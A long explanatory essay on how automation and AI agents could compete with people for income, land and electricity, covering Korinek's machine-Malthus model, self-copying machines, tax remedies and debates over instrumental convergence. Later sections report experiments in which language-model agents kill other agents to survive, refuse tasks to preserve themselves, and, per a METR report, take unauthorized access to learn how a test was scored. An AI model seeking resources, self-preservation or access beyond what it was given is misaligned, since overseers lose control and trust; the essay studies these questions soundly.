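Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to profits. After automation it produces 120, with 20 going to wages and 100 to profits. Companies can still sell everything if workers spend their 20 and owners spend their 100 on new equipment and goods for themselves. But workers now buy only a sixth of what the economy produces.

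Citadel Securities also argues that measured output can't keep rising while total spending collapses, because the national accounts define the two as equal. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", but it doesn't rule out a slump. The accounts count unsold goods as investment in inventory, so the totals match even when companies have misjudged demand. Companies then cut production, and output falls along with spending.

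The reply also cites labour data from early 2026, when job postings for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier and daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence against an immediate collapse, but they are little guide to a future in which AI can do most jobs. Citadel Securities accepts that labour's share of income could collapse in that future, and expects democratic governments to respond with regulation and changes to taxes and spending.

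The reply shows that the goods could find buyers, but it doesn't show that people who have lost their wages would be among them. It also leaves out what the owners' spending does to prices. If they invest their 100 in data centres, they buy electricity, land and electricians' time. This keeps total demand up, but it can also make necessities more expensive for people whose wages have fallen. (Korinek has taken this to its limit with an economy made up only of machines.)

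Wages can stagnate for a long time even while the economy grows. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that some commentators see a closer precedent in the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when Britain's output per person rose but wages stagnated. Allen believes that the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Smith's essay reports somewhat better growth, with the median American earning about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation, but that is less than 1% a year.

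## What happens when machines multiply or own property?

The owners who replace workers as customers in Citadel Securities' account are all people. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, considered what would happen if some of the income went towards maintaining and multiplying the machines themselves. (Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that human numbers grow until people have only just enough to live on.)

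Korinek describes people and machines in the same way, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment that somebody invests in. In his account, both take in resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, which he calls *absorption*. A family's groceries count as absorption, and so do a data centre's electricity and replacement chips. Both also supply work and have a *subsistence cost*, the amount each must absorb for its numbers to stay constant. The number of people or machines grows when they absorb more than this and shrinks when they absorb less.

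Machines can multiply without wanting anything, for example when a company spends its profits on more servers. Korinek (2018) notes in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* that absorbing resources does not require consciousness.

### People and machines on the same land

In the simplest version of the model, people and machines work on a fixed amount of land and produce a single good, which both of them absorb:

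Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is total output, and T is the amount of land, which can stand for any input in fixed supply. L_h people each do A_h units of work, and L_m machines each do A_m. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to landowners, and 1 − α goes to whoever does the work. The formula adds human and machine work together, so a machine can do any job a person can, though perhaps faster or slower.

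Each person needs s_h units of output to subsist, and each machine needs s_m. In the long run, the numbers of people and machines, L_h and L_m, adjust until they need all output, Y, to subsist, so that s_h L_h + s_m L_m = Y.

Suppose people own all the land. They gain from a machine only if it adds more to output than it absorbs. Each additional worker on a fixed piece of land adds less than the average worker produces, because everyone has less land to work with. In this formula, an additional worker adds 1 − α times the average. Before there are machines, people live on the average, since they collect the rent as well as their pay. A machine has to cover its upkeep from what it adds. Machines therefore help people when

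(1 − α) A_m/s_m ≥ A_h/s_h

If the two sides are equal, a machine just pays for itself and people neither gain nor lose.

Suppose landowners receive half of all income (α = 1/2), and T, A_h, s_h and s_m all equal 1. People then gain from a machine only if it does at least twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep. A machine that did 1.5 times as much work would be better than a person at every job, but the first one would add only 0.75 to output and use 1 in upkeep, so people who owned everything would not build it. However, the same land could support either 1.5 such machines or 1 person, so machines that owned land could still outnumber people.

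Now suppose a machine does four times as much work as a person (A_m = 4). The first machine adds 2 to output and uses up 1, so landowners want more machines. Each further machine adds less. Once total work has risen from 1 to 4, another machine would add only the 1 it uses up. Output is then 2, which supports 1.33 units of people and 0.67 units of machines, where a unit could be a million.

The next table shows what the land supports if machines own part of it and use the rent to multiply.

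| People's share of the land | People | Machines | Total output | Pay for one person's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no machines exist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Four fifths | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| Five ninths | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Two sevenths | 0.58 | 2.92 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 | – |

When people own five ninths of the land, the land supports as many of them as it did before machines existed. When they own less, it supports fewer, although total output is at least three times as high as before. Output is highest when there are no people left.

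The last row also shows who could buy the goods if people didn't. Machines can produce everything for other machines, and Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand.

When people own all the land, machines earn only their upkeep, whether they are somebody's property or legally free. Korinek calls the legally free machines "emancipated but broke".

Even when people own all the land, pay falls from 0.50 to 0.25, a quarter of what a person needs to live. People gain only because rents double from 0.50 to 1. The model treats all landowning people as one group, so it doesn't show what happens to a person who owns nothing. She cannot live on her pay in any row of the table, but her shortfall grows from half of her needs to three quarters.

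The model assumes that people keep having more children until they are back at subsistence, which people in rich countries don't do. If their numbers stayed at 1 while they owned all the land, each would have 1.25 to live on, a quarter more than before. This makes the second row better for people than it looks, but doesn't help people in the lower rows. The population could also decline without famine if housing and education became so expensive that couples had fewer than two children.

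### Three exceptions

Korinek also has a general version with many goods and machines that keep improving. He concludes that the human population and the output added by extra human work both fall toward zero unless one of three conditions holds.

People are safe if machines own no property, so that people collect all the rent. In the example, a person's wages still keep falling as machines improve, but rising rents more than make up for the loss.

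People are also safe if none of the fixed factors that human goods require is valuable to machines. This condition makes Thiel's claim about resources exact, because it depends on what machines use, not on whether they eat. It fails if farmland can be used for solar panels that power servers. A shortage of gas turbines or memory chips doesn't violate it, because companies can eventually make more, so their supply isn't fixed.

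The remaining exception is when machines need something that can't be made at all without human work. If every chip factory needed human engineers whom no machine could replace, the growth of machines would raise demand for engineers. The exception would not cover nurses whose patients insist on a human, because machines don't need nursing.

Korinek states this result without proof, and in the one-good example it holds only if machines also acquire the land. If people kept five ninths of the land while each machine became 25 times more productive, the land would support about 20 units of people instead of 1. So more productive machines crowd people out only if people also lose their share of scarce resources.

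People could lose resources to machines through ordinary sales. Korinek suggests that machines might accumulate resources because they are more productive or more patient. A machine that earns more from an acre can pay more for it, and people who would rather spend now will accept the offer. He also mentions that machines could take resources outside the market, as computer viruses do when they use other people's computers.

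In 2018 Korinek thought that some of this might already be happening. He pointed to rising pay for programmers, rising land prices in Silicon Valley and the falling share of income that goes to workers. He also compared technology companies to self-maintaining machines, because they absorb a lot of resources and their shareholders have little control over them. This evidence is weak, because building restrictions alone can make Silicon Valley land expensive and a company's profits still belong to its shareholders.

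### Rich people and poor machines

The economist Robin Hanson has long expected intelligent machines to multiply until they earn only enough to keep running. In a 2011 Econlib post, his colleague Bryan Caplan restated the forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that people would keep getting richer even as their numbers grew. In this forecast, machines are cheap and near-perfect substitutes for workers, so wages for both fall to what a machine needs to keep running. People still live well above subsistence because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

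This is close to the second row of the table, except that Caplan's people use the rent to live better, while Korinek's use it to increase their numbers. One reader replied that the human population would eventually catch up if artificial wombs made large families easy.

Other readers raised the more immediate problem that pay would fall to the cost of running a machine, which is probably less than a person needs to live on. Many people own nothing but their labour. One reader added that rising land rents would leave anyone without land struggling to pay for a place to live. The reading notes in *Superintelligence 17* describe a similar scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which wages fall to about the price of the machine substitutes, perhaps below human subsistence, while people with capital become very wealthy.

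The forecast that people will be rich is therefore about an average. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their homes. Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house would gain much value from automation, because it plays no part in making or running machines. They note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A homeowner would have somewhere to live, which is worth a lot in Korinek's scenario, but little rental income to buy food with.

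The owners also might not all remain human in the usual sense. An article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business describes two scenarios that Korinek considered with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. In one, machines act independently of people. In the other, the richest people use technology to enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. In both, the more productive group takes a growing share of scarce resources and pushes most people below subsistence. A law that stopped machines from owning property would not prevent the second scenario, because enhanced people would already have property rights.

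### Machines that copy themselves

People can also lose out even when they own everything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own the companies and all the electricity, which is in fixed supply. Software determines how each machine's output is split between new machines that run the same software and goods for people.

Suppose that H machines produce 4H/(1 + H) units with the available electricity, and that each machine wears out after one round of production. One machine produces 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, which is the most they can get. Three machines produce 3 units, 50% more than one machine does, but replacing the machines takes all 3 units, so people get nothing.

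The danger comes from small errors in copying. If most machines make one replacement each and a faulty version makes 1.01, the faulty version doubles its numbers relative to the others in about 70 rounds of copying. Market prices can stop the faulty version from spreading if buyers know exactly what software a machine runs, because they pay less for machines that make too many copies. Companies then use fewer of those machines, and the faulty version dies out.

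But if buyers can judge a machine only by noisy signs of its performance, the faulty version always spreads. A smaller error gives it a smaller advantage in numbers, but the price penalty shrinks much faster because a nearly normal machine is hard to tell from a normal one. For small enough errors, the advantage outweighs the penalty, however accurate the monitoring is. The only stable outcome in the model is that machines make only more machines.

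Ely and Szentes note that their machines don't compete directly with people. The machines help people produce things, and no machine tries to obtain anything for itself. People own the electricity, but this doesn't help them because, in the end, nobody produces anything they can buy with the income. So Korinek's first exception requires people to actually control what machines produce, as well as legally own the machines.

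The result assumes that prices are the only defence. A company that found its factories making more machines and fewer goods could replace the software, and a government could order it to. The drift in the model starts small but becomes obvious once it has taken a large share of output. Intervention would be harder if the machines designed their own successors and people could no longer tell which investments were excessive.

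### Work that nobody checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar loss that needs no copying. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may do work that looks right but isn't what anyone wanted. It uses real resources all the same. Catalini and colleagues call this a resource leak and write it as

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) L_a

L_a is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 60% of it, and τ is 0.9. The leak is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100, or 4 units. If work grows to 1,000 units while the verifiable share falls to 20% and τ to 0.8, the leak is 160 units, which is forty times as much waste from ten times as much work.

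Catalini and colleagues calculate new capital as output minus human consumption, wear on equipment and the leak. The leak therefore competes with people for what the economy produces, and Catalini and colleagues compare it to a predator. Measured output can still grow rapidly because it includes the useless work. One of their examples is a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers.

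They also cite Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes at prices set by an algorithm and collapsed in 2021 after overvaluing them. That case is somewhat reassuring, since the losses showed up in the accounts and the company closed the business. The equation is most worrying for work whose faults take years to appear. It is also crude, because it treats a unit of misdirected work as a full unit of lost output. The actual loss could be much smaller (a little wasted electricity) or much larger (a failed power grid).

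Catalini and colleagues think that people's limited time for checking will become the main constraint on the economy. This differs from Korinek's third exception because people need the checking more than machines do. Machines can keep running and multiplying without it. If owners stop paying for checking because it is slow and expensive, human checkers lose their jobs and the leak grows.

Whether the leak is a loss depends on a moral judgement, which Catalini and colleagues represent with a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, AI is a tool and whatever it uses for purposes nobody intended is waste, while if λ is 1, AI is humanity's successor and its consumption counts as much as ours.

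### Is land scarce enough to matter?

Trammell and Patel's essay is not a reply to Korinek, but it contains the best reason to doubt that his model describes the near future. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income, compared with the 50% assumed in the illustration above. The share was far larger in the distant past, and they see few signs that it is rising.

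In Korinek's formula, if land's share, α, is 0.05 and everything else is as before, a machine needs to be only about 5% more productive than a person to benefit people who own the land. If people own all the land, machines multiply until there are roughly 100 billion of them for every person the land originally supported. This illustrates how weakly land limits growth when its share is so small, and isn't a forecast. Trammell and Patel likewise think it will probably be a long time before natural resources become a serious bottleneck.

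A low resource share delays the competition for land but doesn't protect the pay of a worker who owns nothing. However small α is, machines in this example multiply until each earns only its upkeep of 1, and a person who does a quarter as much work as a machine then earns 0.25.

The 5% figure also reflects how scarce land is today. Korinek's simple formula holds the share constant, but it can actually rise as land becomes harder to replace. Trammell and Patel expect it to reach 100% eventually, if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Even a small share of total income can matter a great deal to people who spend most of their own income on food and shelter. Ethanol, for example, made staple foods more expensive even though it used only a small share of the world's crops.

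Today's shortages of power plants and memory chips are mostly a different problem. Trammell and Patel would class both as capital that companies can accumulate. Severe shortages of them may last for years without confirming Korinek's prediction, and an end to the shortages would not refute it.

### Guaranteed incomes and reserved resources

Korinek lists three remedies: a regular subsistence income for everyone, resources reserved for people, and steering the direction of technology.

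A subsistence income has to follow the prices of necessities. The worker in the earlier example needed $27 a day for food and housing. If machines' demand then raised her rent by another $10, a payment of $27 would no longer cover both. Linking the income to average prices might not help, because cheaper software and manufactured goods could cancel out the higher rent in the average.

It also matters who pays for it. In the example with 100 units of land, machine operators spent 180 and people spent 60, which left people with 25 units. If the government takes 120 from the operators and gives it to people, people spend 180 and the operators 60, so people get back their original 75 units. If the money comes from somewhere else and the operators still spend 180, people need an extra 480 to get those 75 units. Taxing the operators works much better because it lowers their bids as well as raising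 people's. The operators would pass some of the tax on, but only to customers who buy computing.

A reserve guarantees people the resource itself. Korinek proposes giving people restricted property rights. The restriction is important because anyone who sells their land is paid only once. People use up electricity, so the equivalent would be a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

There are two ways to run such a reserve. Suppose people hold half the land in Korinek's example. If they farm it themselves without machines, it supports 0.5 units of people. If they may rent it out but not sell it, they share in what the machines produce and it supports 0.93. Renting is clearly better as long as the tenants pay. Farming is safer if they might not, since people would still hold the land and know how to use it. (Both depend on property rights lasting, which is a separate question.)

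Reserves for particular goods could start much smaller. For example, a city could hold back some grid capacity for new homes, which would have helped in west London. That capacity would sit idle, though, whenever the builders were late.

### Steering technology

Governments could fund technology that keeps people useful or that doesn't use the inputs people need. The first approach tries to preserve Korinek's third exception. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to keep human labour a permanent bottleneck, at least as a way to protect democracy. Their argument is good because every company would profit from removing the bottleneck, and only one would have to succeed.

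Protecting particular inputs seems more practical. A data centre that runs on recycled water stops competing for drinking water, whatever its owner intends. But the technology has to avoid the shared input altogether, because using less of it may not help.

In Korinek's model, if people own all the land, it supports 1.33 units of people whether researchers make machines four times as productive or cut each machine's upkeep to a quarter. With the lower upkeep, the land also supports 2.67 units of machines instead of 0.67, so machines absorb the same total in both cases. Similarly, data centres' total electricity use has kept growing even as each AI task needs less power.

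### Taxes on land, energy and machines

*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the future of taxation into two stages. In the first, machines replace most workers, but people still consume what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then raise little, and a consumption tax becomes the main source of revenue. In the second, machines use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax can't capture much of that output, so governments have to tax the machines themselves.

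They treat the second stage like managing a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less to cut later. In a simple version, the best annual tax on the machines' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. Suppose the capital is worth 100 and grows by 10% a year. A 4% tax on the resulting 110 raises 4.4 and leaves 105.6, so next year's revenue is higher. A 10% tax raises 11 at first but leaves only 99, and revenue shrinks every year after that. The rule depends on people's patience, not on what the machines are doing, but it assumes governments can still collect the tax.

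Land is the easiest thing to tax without doing damage, because the amount of land stays the same and owners can't move it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the rent from land and other fixed factors, such as radio spectrum, in both stages. The revenue also grows when people need it most. In the table, total rent rises from 0.5 without machines to 1.5 when people own five ninths of the land.

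At present, however, a land tax would not support everyone. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax can't take more than the rent, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it earned. If resource owners receive 5% of income and average income is $80,000, taxing away their whole share raises $4,000 a person, well short of a living. If automation made the economy ten times larger and the share stayed the same, the tax would raise $40,000 a person.

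Energy is harder to tax because only some of the income from selling electricity is rent, which a government can tax with little harm to supply. Taxing the earnings of new plants would discourage people from building them. In a region as short of capacity as PJM's, this could easily raise household bills. A tax on electricity use would also fall on households, unless they got an exemption or a refund.

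Another option is to tax AI services. *Position*, a paper in favour of "token taxes", defines them as surcharges on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. It argues that governments could enforce them through existing systems for overseeing computing. In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would apply such a tax only to sales to final consumers. They think taxes on computing equipment or robots would discourage useful investment at that point and should wait for the second stage. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* also opposes taxing computing now, arguing that the case for it rests on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

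That is a reasonable objection to using a compute tax to raise money. It is weaker if the aim is to protect households from competition for electricity, because Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave out taxes meant to change behaviour. A token tax on consumers would do little to reduce that competition, since it would not cover the electricity that companies use to train new models or run AI for other businesses. A charge on data centres' electricity use at peak hours would address the competition more directly.

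Governments could also act before wages fall, by buying shares in AI companies through a public fund or by giving every citizen a stake. Korinek and Lockwood favour such preparations because they spread the gains without taxing investment. But a fund that held only AI companies could miss the gains if they went to landowners. In Korinek's example, machines end up earning only their upkeep and landowners receive all the surplus. Trammell and Patel, however, expect shares to do better than land for a long time. Holding both would protect the fund in either case.

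Whichever tax a country chooses, the machines can be moved abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors earn 5% a year and put all new money into a country with lower taxes, they will have twice as much capital there in around a decade. At a return of 100%, which they think full automation might make possible, it takes a year. They conclude that taxing capital will require international agreement and that reaching one will get harder. A country that drove its data centres away would free up land and electricity for its residents but lose the revenue meant to pay their incomes.

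## Would advanced machines want resources for themselves?

Machines can multiply and use up land or electricity without wanting anything, as they do in Korinek's model and in Ely and Szentes's model. Thiel thought computers were not even smart enough to want electricity, which leaves open whether smarter ones would. Whether machines want resources affects how much they would take and what would make them stop.

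### Four sources of demand

A robot that picks strawberries needs electricity and spare parts to run, just as a refrigerator does, whether or not it has anything like a goal.

The robot's owner may want more than the robot needs. If strawberries sell well, she buys another field and ten more robots. That demand comes from her and, ultimately, from the people who eat the strawberries.

A capable robot might also seek resources as an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals. If the owner tells it to pick as much fruit as possible next year, it might reserve extra charging slots in case of power cuts, or buy water from a neighbour before a drought. It doesn't need these things to run today, and the owner didn't ask for them.

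Finally, the robot might want electricity for its own sake, as a hungry person wants food, and still want it when there was no fruit left to pick.

Only the last of these four cases resembles hunger, but all four push up the price of electricity in the same way. The demand would end for a different reason in each case. A more efficient robot needs less power to run, and the owner stops expanding when people stop buying strawberries. A robot that gathers electricity in order to pick fruit has no reason to gather more than the fruit requires. If it wanted electricity for its own sake, it would keep wanting more even after all of these conditions were met.

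*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes software agents that earn cryptocurrency and use it to bid for processor time and electricity. Xu also asserts, without evidence, that machines have no drive to survive or prosper. Even if that is true, these agents would bid against households for electricity.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources unless their designers acted to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

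The argument starts with a machine that has a goal and is good at working out how to reach it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill at prediction and planning.

The next premise is that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goal. A brilliant machine could, in principle, have no goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. He says that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring, so he and Thiel agree on this point.

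Bostrom then argues that some things help with nearly every goal. The sand counter needs vehicles and cameras, the pi calculator needs computers, and both need energy. Money can buy all of these. A machine that is good at planning will therefore gather such things whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis* because agents with very different goals converge on the same means.

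People accumulate far more than they need, often to gain status or attract a mate. Bostrom thinks a machine with nobody to impress could still have reason to gather more than a modest amount, because it could turn extra energy and matter into faster computing, backup systems or defences. Each of these would also become easier to produce as technology improved.

None of this requires the machine to feel anything. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading. People have no drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

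Bostrom also limits the claim in two ways. A machine may not benefit enough from gathering more resources to justify the effort if it has no easy way to collect or use them. Rivals of similar power may also already hold the resources it would have taken. Both limits apply today, when companies wait for gas turbines and grid connections.

### Goals with a ceiling

Suppose one machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, while another's is to make exactly 32. If each paperclip takes a unit of energy, the first machine will use all the energy it can get, while the second seems to need 32 units.

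Bostrom points out that a limited goal may not limit the resources a machine wants. A machine whose goal is to make 32 good paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it has a reason to check. Suppose it starts 99% sure, and each inspection uses one unit of energy and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first inspection raises its chance of having succeeded by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero. If using energy has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it will keep inspecting the paperclips and gathering energy for more inspections forever.

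A small penalty for using energy is enough to stop the machine. If it considers using one unit of energy as bad as losing 0.05 percentage points of certainty, it inspects twice and stops at 34 units. If its goal is only to be 99% sure of having made 32 paperclips, it doesn't inspect at all.

However, a high electricity price restrains a machine only if the machine has some other use for the money. An owner removes that restraint by giving the machine a large budget for a single task and no credit for what it saves.

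A near deadline can also limit how many resources a machine would gather, even if its goal has no ceiling on quantity. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it, because that would delay the milk.

### Does the urge to acquire come from evolution?

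The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker doubt that advanced machines would seize resources for themselves. They trace the drive to dominate to evolution rather than to intelligence. Animals that fought for food, territory and rank left more descendants, and people inherited some of their motives. Machines have no such ancestry, so on this view people who expect a clever machine to be greedy are wrongly generalising from primates to all minds.

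This is a strong objection to the idea that machines will want more resources as they get smarter. But Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on a drive to dominate. A chess program captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, even though it never evolved to enjoy conquest. Someone who shares LeCun and Pinker's view can reply that people choose the program's goals and can make them modest. That is a good reply as long as designers can reliably give machines the goals they intend, which is a separate question from where human greed came from.

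Machines could also acquire evolved motives indirectly. Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about getting food, money and safety, so they may reproduce the motives it describes. Selection among machines that copy themselves could also favour those that use more resources, as in Ely and Szentes's model.

Some evidence suggests that training can turn a means into an end. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple game-playing agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A machine trained in settings where success always began with gathering energy might likewise keep gathering energy it had no use for, which would be close to wanting it for its own sake. Thorstad doubts that the result applies to language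 models, which can easily explain why the agent's behavior would be a mistake. A model that can explain a mistake may still make it, but he is right that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow's main objection is that Bostrom too quickly infers what a machine would do from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he won't try to become one, because he values his time more than the money and would probably fail.

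Some people reply that a superintelligent machine would find resources much easier to acquire. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that gathering resources would have little downside for the machine therefore means assuming something about its desires, and under the orthogonality thesis, we shouldn't do that.

To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a machine with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that when it faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. For example, it is as likely to prefer taking over a power station as calculating more digits of pi.

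The result changes when one choice leads to others. Suppose a machine can take only one of five prizes, and must either take today's or wait for a later one. If its desires are random, today's prize is its favourite one time in five, so it waits four times in five. Gallow concludes that such a machine tends to choose actions that allow it more choices later. It also somewhat favours actions with predictable results, and in many cases it tends to keep its present desires.

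Gallow warns that a bias towards having choices is different from a bias towards survival or wealth, even though money and stored energy seem like obvious ways to keep options open. He describes a machine that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette offers more possible choices later, so a machine with random desires is more likely to choose it, even though it might be destroyed.

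Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He defines an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, where a result can be either certain or a set of probabilities. An option that lets a machine do everything another option does, and more, is at least as good for any final goal. Money, energy and computing power can widen this range. Tarsney admits that this idealises them, since no real resource helps with every goal and acquiring one usually means giving up something else.

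He also shows that "more power" is not always well defined. For example, a machine might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each.

| What the machine cares about | Chance of success if it rules one outcome out | Chance of success if it raises one outcome |
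|---|---|---|
| Avoiding one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Reaching one good outcome | 11% | 25% |

Tarsney calls a machine that only wants to avoid a disaster "easy to please", and one that is satisfied by very few outcomes "hard to please". An easily pleased machine might buy a backup generator and nothing more, while a hard-to-please one might spend the same money on a gamble that is unlikely to succeed. Without knowing something about a machine's goals, nobody can tell which option gives it more power or predict which it will choose.

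Gallow and Tarsney both find that agents with unknown goals often favour keeping their options open, but they disagree, mainly about how often gathering resources helps them do so. Tarsney thinks the thesis is most useful for predicting what a machine will do when the machine has a good chance of near-total control, which would serve almost any goal. He thinks it is much less useful when the machine has many powerful rivals, because seeking power is then risky and takes a lot of resources.

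Other philosophers question other steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and finds the existing accounts inadequate. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that a rational agent must protect its present goals from change. If they are right, a rational machine need not resist an owner who replaces its goal with a more modest one.

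These arguments matter most when nobody knows what a machine's goals are. But a company that puts an AI agent in charge of a business gives it a goal that money and computing power plainly help with. We don't need a theorem about random desires to predict that the agent will try to get them. It's uncertain how much it would gather beyond what its owner would have approved.

### How much would machines take?

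Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophe confuse three claims: that resources would help machines achieve their goals, that machines would pursue resources, and that they would do so almost regardless of the harm to people. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, and he does pursue it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that machines would take everything has to establish the third claim.

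Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Thorstad also discusses a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open, and so favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that we can't learn much about a particular machine's values by counting the values it could have. There are many ways to harm an old lady and few ways to help her across the road, but it isn't luck that keeps a decent person from becoming a robber. A person's character depends on how they grew up, just as a machine's values depend on how its designers trained it.

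These are good objections to the claim that machines would probably take everything, but machines could compete with people for resources while taking far less. Someone who would never steal can still outbid you for a house. Similarly, a machine that wanted only a moderate amount of resources and carefully obeyed the law could still make electricity more expensive, as ethanol production did with maize.

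Thorstad also argues that language models understand human instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer told only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

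That is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it has a task to finish. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents working on an assigned test had taken access nobody had given them, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. That looks more like an instrumental goal than a desire for access for its own sake.

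### Language models on a grid

Two recent experiments put language models in simulated worlds where they need energy to keep going. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid, and replaces those agents with eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gets 50 from a square with food. It can also share energy, kill another agent to take its energy, or use 150 units to copy itself.

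The agents survived and multiplied without being told to. When food was plentiful, the population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially. The researchers ran this test only on that model because paying for all the copies would have been very expensive.

Some agents behaved as though there was a limit to how much energy they would seek. In another test, which capped the population at 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, although they also had enough.

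In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere, so an agent that stood still would last about 20 turns. Killing the other would let an agent live longer, but neither could survive indefinitely. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

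Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

The researchers interpret GPT-4o's drop in aggression as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when told it was only playing. It seems at least as plausible that the model was continuing the kind of story the prompt suggested. A genuine instinct would presumably persist when someone calls the situation a game, as hunger does, but one sentence removed most of the behaviour. The percentages also look like the results of only six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

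In a separate test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o and three smaller models complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami describe this as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent may also avoid the poison because dying on the way would stop it from collecting the treasure. The avoidance could also come from training on many stories in which people avoid poison. The three models that always went ahead are further evidence against a universal instinct for self-preservation.

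### Agents that pay to keep running

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) simulated a world closer to a real business. Each of its 24 main simulations lasted up to 25 days and had six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its language model. The simulation removed any agent that ran out of energy. Agents could gain more by solving computer-security puzzles worth 14, 22 or 34 units, but there were only three puzzles a day for all six agents.

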